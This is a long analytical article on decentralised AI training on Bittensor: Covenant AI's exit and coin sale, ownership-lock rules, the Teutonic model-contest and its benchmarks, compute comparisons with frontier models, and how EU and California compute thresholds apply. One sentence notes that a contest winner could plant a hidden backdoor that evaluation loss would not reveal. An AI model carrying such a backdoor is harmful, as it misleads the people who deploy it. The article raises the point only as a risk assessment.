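The blockchain records trades and privileged operations, so anyone could use it to settle several of the factual disputes. They could add up Steeves's sales, compare the sale dates with those of the disputes, and see how the three subnets' income changed afterwards. They could also search for any privileged operation that reduced the subnets' payments before 9 April. Neither The Block nor TAO Daily reports such a search.

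The records also show which keys approved each upgrade and when. Someone could use them to test much of the Tao Papers' claim, but would also have to establish who controlled each key. The blockchain does not record messages between the signers, actions on Discord, or the men's motives.

Bittensor has since made upgrades easier to inspect. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)*, the notice for a July upgrade, explains that the upgrade needs two approvals, one from an automated build system and one from the Triumvirate. Outsiders can rebuild the software from the published code and compare it with the proposed version. This lets them confirm what the upgrade contains before it takes effect, but they have no say in whether it is approved.

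### The sale and the fall in price

Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold his subnet coins for about 37,000 TAO. TAO Daily, citing blockchain records, lists two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. The wallet then held about 37,213 TAO, worth roughly $10.8 million.

The Block reports that TAO fell from $338 to $285, or about 15%, within two hours of the announcement. It then rose to $294 and later dropped to about $262, about 22% below its starting price. TAO Daily cites estimates that subnet coins lost more than $300 million in value, around thirty times what Dare received.

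Selling a subnet's coins takes TAO out of that subnet's trading pool and lowers the coins' price, so the sale directly hurt other investors in Covenant AI's three subnets. The price of TAO itself probably fell because Bittensor had lost its best-known project and investors expected more selling. The sale did not directly lower it, because Dare received TAO for the coins and that TAO was still in the wallet when observers found the wallet.

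Many in the Bittensor community accused Dare of cheating investors. The sale is hard to defend as fair to investors, who had no warning. But it is weak evidence about whether his criticisms were true, because a founder who believed one man controlled the network would also have had a reason to sell.

### A rule for replacing absent owners

Dare could keep receiving the owner's 18% of subnet 3's new coins after leaving, because Bittensor could not transfer ownership without the owner's key. During a community call, Steeves described this as a gap in the rules, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*. In April he urged people not to buy subnet 3's coin while Dare held the key.

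On the night of the exit, Steeves announced a remedy that would base ownership of a subnet on how many of its coins a team locked up and for how long. COINTURK NEWS reported that the change would start with mature subnets, including Covenant AI's former three. TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up* explains that locking began in late May, at first only as a public signal of commitment. Bittensor (2026) gives a July release as the start of ownership based on locked coins.

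Locked coins gradually build up a score that Bittensor calls conviction. In Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, a challenger who permanently locks m coins has, after t days, a score of

m · (1 − e^(−t/43)).

To take over a subnet at least a year old, a challenger needs a score above both the owner's score and 18% of the eligible coins. Eligible coins exclude burned coins and those held by the network. If 6 million coins are eligible, the threshold is 1.08 million. A challenger who locks 1.2 million coins must reach 90% of their full score to meet it, which takes about 100 days. The owner's locked coins count immediately, so an owner who notices the challenge can lock more and stay ahead.

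The threshold was originally 10%, and everyone's locked coins counted towards it. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains the change in August and estimates what a takeover would cost on the 88 subnets old enough to qualify. The median estimate rose from 2,182 TAO under the original rule to 3,915 TAO. On 21 subnets a challenger could not buy enough coins in a single purchase at any price, and no challenger was leading on any of the 88.

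These rules would not have prevented Dare's sale, because an owner need not lock any coins until a challenger appears, but they would eventually let someone else take over the income of an owner who had left. They do not address Dare's main complaint, since changes to the threshold still go through the Triumvirate. It is not clear whether Dare has given up the key to subnet 3.

### How Teutonic works

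Teutonic launched on 13 April. Steeves, who had co-designed Gauntlet, called the old approach too limited because it "forced everyone onto the same hardware", according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. The need for eight B200s was a limitation, but Gauntlet let owners change their training code and use faster machines.

In Teutonic, participants compete to improve a single model, the "king". Each challenger trains a copy however they like and submits the whole model. If it beats the king, it becomes the new king, and its owner receives the subnet's entire reward for miners until another challenger wins. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) had distinguished such contests from joint training and listed subnet 3 under the latter.

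Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the download page for the first finished model, describes how the software compares two models:

1. It selects passages of 2,048 tokens using a value from the blockchain block that contains the submission.
2. For each passage, it subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's.
3. It draws a random sample from these differences, with repeats allowed, and averages it. It does this 10,000 times.
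4. The challenger wins if about 9,990 of the 10,000 averages exceed 0.0015.

The repeated sampling, a statistical method called the bootstrap, makes a lucky win unlikely. For example, if a challenger improves the loss by 0.004 on average, it wins with a standard error of 0.0005, which puts the lower limit at about 0.0025, but loses with a standard error of 0.001, which puts the limit at about 0.0009.

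This design avoids several problems that Covenant AI had to solve. Competitors do not exchange updates, so they do not need SparseLoCo. An entry with 8.6 billion parameters takes up 17.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per value, and the competitor uploads it only once. A competitor gains nothing by copying the king, because the copy has the same loss.

In the Teutonic contest, only the winner's training enters the model, so competitors' computing power is not combined. A hundred equally good competitors would improve the model hardly any faster than one, apart from the benefit of choosing the best of a hundred attempts. In the Covenant-72B run, by contrast, about 17 peers contributed to the model in every round, so together they covered far more text than one could have.

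The Teutonic-I contest ran from 2 June to 10 August. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels, so the other 91% of entries contributed nothing directly to the model. In the Covenant-72B run, 31% of submitted updates went unused. These percentages are not directly comparable as measures of wasted computing, because some Teutonic entries may have needed little training.

A king lasted a little over eight hours on average. Competitors who trained for several days would usually have faced a much better king by the time they finished, so the contest favoured quick, small improvements and suited refining an existing model better than training one from scratch.

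The risk of a hidden backdoor, which a low loss would not reveal, is also greater with Teutonic than with Covenant-72B, because a Teutonic winner supplies every parameter, while a Covenant-72B peer supplied only about a twentieth of each shared step.

### What Teutonic-I learned from others

Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion parameters, although the project markets it as a 10-billion-parameter model. It scores higher than Covenant-72B on ten of the eleven tests that Dendrite Holdings reports. The table shows some of these scores, along with those of Quasar-10B, a model with the same type of architecture.

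| Test | Quasar-10B | Teutonic-I | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.9 | 63.8 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag | 62.4 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| BBH | 31.3 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| Average of all eleven | 43.3 | 62.3 | 57.6 |

Reaching these scores with less than an eighth of the parameters would be a considerable improvement for anyone who wants to run a model. But the scores are weak evidence that a contest trains models better than cooperation does, because Teutonic-I probably did not start from random parameters.

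According to SILX AI's *Quasar-10B*, that model began with the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. SILX AI replaced some of the attention layers and trained the result on 30 billion tokens. Dendrite Holdings does not name the model that started the Teutonic-I contest, but a competitor's entry suggests that it was also based on Qwen3.5. The entry, which trainingbot (2026) published in July as *teutonic-5fuv4371ok-auto92*, has Teutonic-I's dimensions and includes code files for Qwen3.5.

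If Quasar-10B was the starting point, much of the improvement during the contest may have come from recovering abilities that Alibaba's model lost when SILX AI altered it. Comparing the published parameters of the three models would probably show whether they are related. Covenant-72B, by contrast, was trained from scratch.

Dendrite Holdings acknowledges other gaps. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the page does not identify the 12 datasets used in the contest or describe any check for test questions in them. It also lacks the files needed to split text into tokens, so users must find matching ones to run the model. The released version is the 191st king, from 1 August, although challengers won about a dozen more duels after that. This suggests that a lower loss in the contest no longer reliably indicated a better model.

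A conversational model followed in September. CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview* describes it as continuing the Qwen3.5 line. It scores 88.6 on MATH-500, compared with 68.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, but trails it on the MMLU-Pro exam, 69.8 to 73.2. CortexLM had first published scores of about 20 for Qwen on both, then corrected them after finding that its test settings had cut off Qwen's answers.

### The promise of a trillion parameters

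In April, Steeves promised a model with one billion parameters within a week, one with 30 billion within a month and eventually one with a trillion. BlockEden.xyz reported on 22 April that the trillion-parameter run was about four weeks away. The run was due to coincide with American regulators' review of an investment fund that would hold TAO.

The first contest used a model with 0.9 billion parameters. Its loss fell from about 13, roughly what random guessing gives, to just above 5 after 372 evaluations. The expected loss in the project's plan was about 2.0 at that size. Steeves later announced a model with 24 billion parameters that would run the same layers several times. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* presents this design as a way to get more reasoning from fewer parameters. There is no sign of a finished release.

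The next contest model is Teutonic-II, the untrained 110-billion-parameter model whose description greyAll reproduced in August. It uses about 7.3 billion of its parameters for each token. Competitors may have made progress since August, but as of December 2026 the largest trained model known to have come from the contests is Teutonic-I, which has less than 1% of the promised trillion parameters.

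Scaling the contest up will be difficult. Training every parameter of a trillion-parameter model with AdamW at full precision requires about 16 terabytes of chip memory for the parameters, gradients and running averages. A machine with eight B200s has about 1.44 terabytes, so each competitor would need at least a dozen of these machines with fast connections between them. Covenant AI's method would have a similar requirement, since each peer held a complete copy of the model, but it would combine the work of everyone who could afford to join. Competitors in Teutonic could reduce the memory they need by changing only part of the model, but this would be more useful for refining a trained model than for training one from random parameters.

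Dare said Covenant AI would continue working on decentralised training outside Bittensor and would soon announce new projects. There is no sign so far of another model or training run from the company. Covenant-72B remains free to download and train further, but subnet 3 has started each of its later contests from a different model.

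## The distance to frontier models and the rules that count computing power

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP), and one 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is almost 2,000 times as high. Lawmakers use FLOP counts to decide which models to regulate. Covenant-72B is above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP but far below its higher threshold of 10²⁵ and California's threshold of 10²⁶.

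### The size of the run

To process a token, a model multiplies nearly every parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out the gradient takes about four more. The total is therefore

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

This rule of thumb leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads, which add 2% to 4% for passages this short. It also counts the input table, about 3% of the parameters, which the model only uses to look up values, so the two errors nearly cancel. The number of tokens is less certain, and using the uncorrected 1.23 trillion would give 5.4 × 10²³. Including the computation for updates that never entered the model would raise the main estimate to about 7 × 10²³, assuming each update came from a full round of training.

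Frontier companies publish little about the computing power they use, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from a model's benchmark scores. An undated Epoch AI overview lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run. Parekh (2026) reports a newer New York Times estimate in the newsletter issue *AI*. The estimate is 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1, from 2018, and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra. The second figure is about fifty million times the first, which works out to roughly 9 × 10²⁶.

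| Run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9 × 10²⁶ | 1,900 times |

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs belong to the same Blackwell generation as the B200s in the Covenant-72B run. At their actual pace, Covenant-72B's peers would need about 470 years to do GPT-6 Astra's training. 100,000 B200s working together at 35% of their maximum speed would finish Covenant-72B's training in under two hours.

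### When the gap would close

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. The largest decentralised runs were then about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continue, the gap G shrinks by a factor of four every year and closes after

t = ln G / ln 4 years.

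A 1,000-fold gap closes in 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives 5.5 years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, so it presumably used less rounded figures.

The computing power used to train frontier models was still growing 5-fold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). GPT-6 Astra used 1,900 times as much as Covenant-72B. If training runs over the internet grow 20-fold a year, that gap would close in 5.4 years, around spring 2032. Epoch AI's estimate from a year earlier was mid-2031. The date is now later because internet runs have fallen behind their trend. At 20-fold a year, somebody should by now have finished a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and there is no sign of one.

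The trend also began from almost nothing. Epoch AI reports a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which puts the starting point at around 10¹⁸ operations. A single B200 at full speed could do that in under eight minutes. Growth from such a base says little about how fast developers can add thousands of expensive machines, and the forecast is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Assumption | Years until the gap closes |
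|---|---|
| Internet runs grow 20-fold a year | 5.4 |
| The same, but they need six times the computing for equal quality | 6.7 |
| Internet runs grow 10-fold a year | 10.9 |
| Internet runs grow 5-fold a year, like the frontier | never |

Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to judge how far the growth could go. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same sum would pay for an AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

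From these comparisons Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their present growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, 5,000-fold growth takes only 2.8 years. If internet runs grew at that rate from Covenant-72B's size and stopped at the Bitcoin-based limit, they would reach it in late 2029. By then the frontier would be about 33 times further on if it kept its own pace. Frontier growth may slow, since frontier companies also need ever more money and electricity, and a slowdown would narrow the gap without any progress in internet training.

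One of Epoch AI's figures understates the gap. It lists the Templar network's effective speed as 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. Covenant-72B's total computation, averaged over 91 days of rounds, comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a fifteenth of that figure. Epoch AI's figure is close to what 24.4 peers would reach if every chip ran at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice a B200's true maximum for ordinary 16-bit training. Epoch AI apparently compared the network's theoretical maximum with the speed of a data centre that it assumed to run at 30% of its maximum. At the speed the network achieved, the data centre is about 5,000 times faster.

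### Money, peers, batches and memory

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. It doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips.

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 800 million B200-hours at Covenant-72B's efficiency, which would cost between $1.8 billion and $4 billion at the rental prices of early 2026. Bittensor issues about 3,600 TAO a day, and miners receive roughly 41% of it. At $300 a coin, miners across all subnets together earn about $160 million a year, so even the low estimate equals eleven years of their pay. A much higher coin price would help, but the peers' owners would then depend on investors staying enthusiastic for the whole run.

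Adding peers brings a cost of its own, because DiLoCo gets worse with more copies of the model. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so training needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, M copies need

M^(ln 1.5 / ln 8) ≈ M^0.195

times as much, or six times for 10,000 copies. For 20 copies the rule gives 1.8, whereas the formulas of Charles and colleagues imply about 1.3 for a model of Covenant-72B's size. The penalty may therefore be milder for large models, but nobody has measured it with thousands of copies.

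SparseLoCo's exchange can support fewer peers, because each peer downloads every other peer's update. Even at 4.3 gigabits per second, the speed that the reported 70-second exchange would require, the downloads would take as long as the 20 minutes of computing once the network had about 325 peers. A larger network would need to add updates together at intermediate points before passing them on.

Batch size is a less obvious limit. Each peer contributed 393,216 tokens to a step. With 10,000 peers, a step would cover 3.9 billion tokens, and training would use up all 1.1 trillion tokens in nine exchanges. Beyond a certain size, a bigger batch mostly gives a more precise estimate of the same gradient, so the model still needs about as many steps.

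Epoch AI assumes that the useful batch size grows with the 0.3 power of the amount of training text. In a run 1,900 times larger, with the increase split equally between parameters and text, both would grow about 43-fold. The useful batch would grow only about threefold, enough for some 62 peers at the same batch per peer. Each peer would need around 4,800 B200s to finish in the same 91 days. More, smaller peers could share the batch, but there would be more updates to download, and each update would be noisier.

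The 43-fold larger model would also have 3.1 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model Steeves promised. In Covenant AI's design, every participant would need at least 35 machines with eight B200s each to train a copy. Each peer would therefore be a data centre, and most of the owners able to take part would be companies.

### Smaller and mixed machines

Developers can get around the memory limit by splitting the model itself among participants, as Macrocosmos did with Orion-100B. This gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between them but quadruples the computing inside them, so a smaller share of training time is spent waiting for data. Epoch AI also points to work by the company Pluralis Research, which compresses this traffic up to 100-fold.

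Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents training on small, mixed machines run by volunteers. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim, but it has since supported it with a training run, Pluralis-8B, which shows that small machines can train a useful model together. Each machine added little, since all 330 together worked at about the speed of two Covenant-72B peers. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take about 50,000 such machines, assuming the larger network lost no efficiency.

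Covenant AI has studied a mixture of the two designs. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-training of LLMs* (2026), Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues let well-equipped participants each hold a complete copy of the model, while weaker participants form groups that each split one. The groups compress the data they pass between layers, and all the copies exchange updates with SparseLoCo. The models they trained had at most about a billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues leave more varied hardware to future work, so Covenant-72B does not test the mixed design.

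Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training than pre-training, is better suited to scattered machines. The model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely have to wait for each other. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model further, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although they leave open whether decentralisation was the cause.

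### Who gets to build AI

Clark considers Covenant-72B a meaningful success for distributed training, but says it mostly shows that the method can produce "non-trivial models that have vague utility". He thinks the shift in power is possible only if distributed training catches up with the frontier, and he contrasts the run's roughly 160 chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for frontier models.

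Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the condition will not be met this decade. Kryś and colleagues add that better methods may not help outsiders catch up, because the largest companies can adopt any useful technique themselves and already have more chips to use it on. Google has done much of the research on DiLoCo. A method that makes it easier to train across distant machines can help a company link its own data centres as easily as it helps strangers pool their hardware.

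Clark also imagines a more modest outcome, in which people's own devices run models from distributed training while the cloud runs proprietary ones. This seems more plausible because the models wouldn't have to match the frontier. Covenant-72B is too large for most personal devices, taking about 36 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, but Pluralis-8B would fit on many. These models would still have to compete with small open models from well-funded developers, trained on far more text. Users would have to value the open training process in itself, or the process would have to give access to text that other developers lack.

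Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training might give access to private data. People and companies hold large amounts of data that they would not hand to an AI developer, and some decentralised methods let a model learn from data without moving it. Covenant-72B was not trained on private data, because Covenant AI supplied the same public web text to every participant.

### Where the run falls under the thresholds

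The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning.

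| Threshold | FLOP | Covenant-72B's total |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.8 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 1/21 |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 1/210 |

Uncertainty about the token count makes no difference here, as even 7 × 10²³ leaves the model in the same place.

Covenant-72B would therefore normally be a general-purpose model under EU law. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most of the required documentation, as long as they pose no systemic risk. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The technical report names the main text collection, which is part of the information required in that summary.

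The higher thresholds are much closer than the frontier because they are fixed. If training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, an internet run would pass 10²⁵ in early 2027 and 10²⁶ late that year. Nothing from 2026 suggests that developers will reach either threshold that soon. But a run on the scale of Folding@home would pass the first threshold, and one on the scale of Bitcoin would pass both. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. So a decentralised project could come under rules meant for the most powerful models while still being far less powerful than they are.

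### Who the provider is

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Covenant AI fits this description well because it chose the design and the training text, directed the training, and released the model on its own page.

The peers' owners are weak candidates for the model's provider. They supplied computing for pay, much as a cloud company does, and neither chose the design nor released the result. They were free to improve the training code, which gave them more influence than a cloud company has, but only over their own updates. The Opentensor Foundation is a weaker candidate still, since the blockchain handled coordination and payment. For models built by a group, the Commission's guidelines name the group's coordinator as the usual provider, subject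 to a case-by-case assessment. That also points to Covenant AI, whose departure from Bittensor doesn't change who released the model.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which for Covenant-72B is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant AI's fine-tuning for conversation used about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so another developer doing similar work would stay far below the limit.

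California's law covers anyone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, and it counts a group acting together as a person. An organiser like Covenant AI would have "initiated" the training even if others owned all the chips. But the strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company funded by a subnet's coins could use more than 10²⁶ operations and still face only the lighter duties, including reports on new models and on serious safety incidents.

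The provider is harder to identify in Subnet 3's later contests, because each winner builds on the previous one and competitors often use pseudonyms. Dendrite Holdings published the first finished model and would be the obvious provider. If nobody had published that model under a name, regulators would have had to choose between the organiser, the last winner and the 202 earlier winners.

### Do such runs weaken the rules?

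Rules based on computing power are easier to enforce when large training runs happen in a few places that are easy to spot. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, according to Kryś and colleagues, who expect this to reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. They argue that low-communication methods make enforcement harder. A run spread over many sites and owners is harder for a government to notice, and monitoring by cloud companies is not developing fast enough to compensate. It may also be harder to stop, because a decentralised network has no single operator that a government can order to shut it down. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres.

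The opposing case is that these methods change where the computing happens, not how much a model needs. Covenant-72B used more chip-hours than an efficient data centre would have. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They also expect the largest companies to keep building the most capable models, and those companies remain easy to identify even when they use several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that companies use several sites because five gigawatts is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

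Covenant-72B is weak evidence for the alarming view that training over the internet lets developers evade regulation. The run used 160 B200 chips in 20 machines, each drawing about 14 kilowatts, for a total of roughly 0.3 megawatts. A rule aimed at giant data centres would not have covered those chips even if they had all been in one building. The run was also public from the start. Its organiser announced it, the blockchain recorded the peers' identities, and at least three organisations could have interrupted it.

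The two sides disagree more about future runs than about this one. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training without a central coordinator and accept that no project has fully achieved it. Covenant-72B used distributed chips but was centrally managed, so its provider is easy to identify. Regulators could handle a larger run of the same kind by dealing with its organiser. A run above 10²⁵ FLOP whose participants also shared the decisions would be hard to regulate, because it would have no large site to inspect and no obvious company to hold responsible.

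Whether governments should worry about that also depends on what such a model could do. Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralised AI by the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, and take no position on whether it is good or bad on balance. They suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. Covenant-72B's capabilities add little risk, because stronger open models were already free to download when it appeared.
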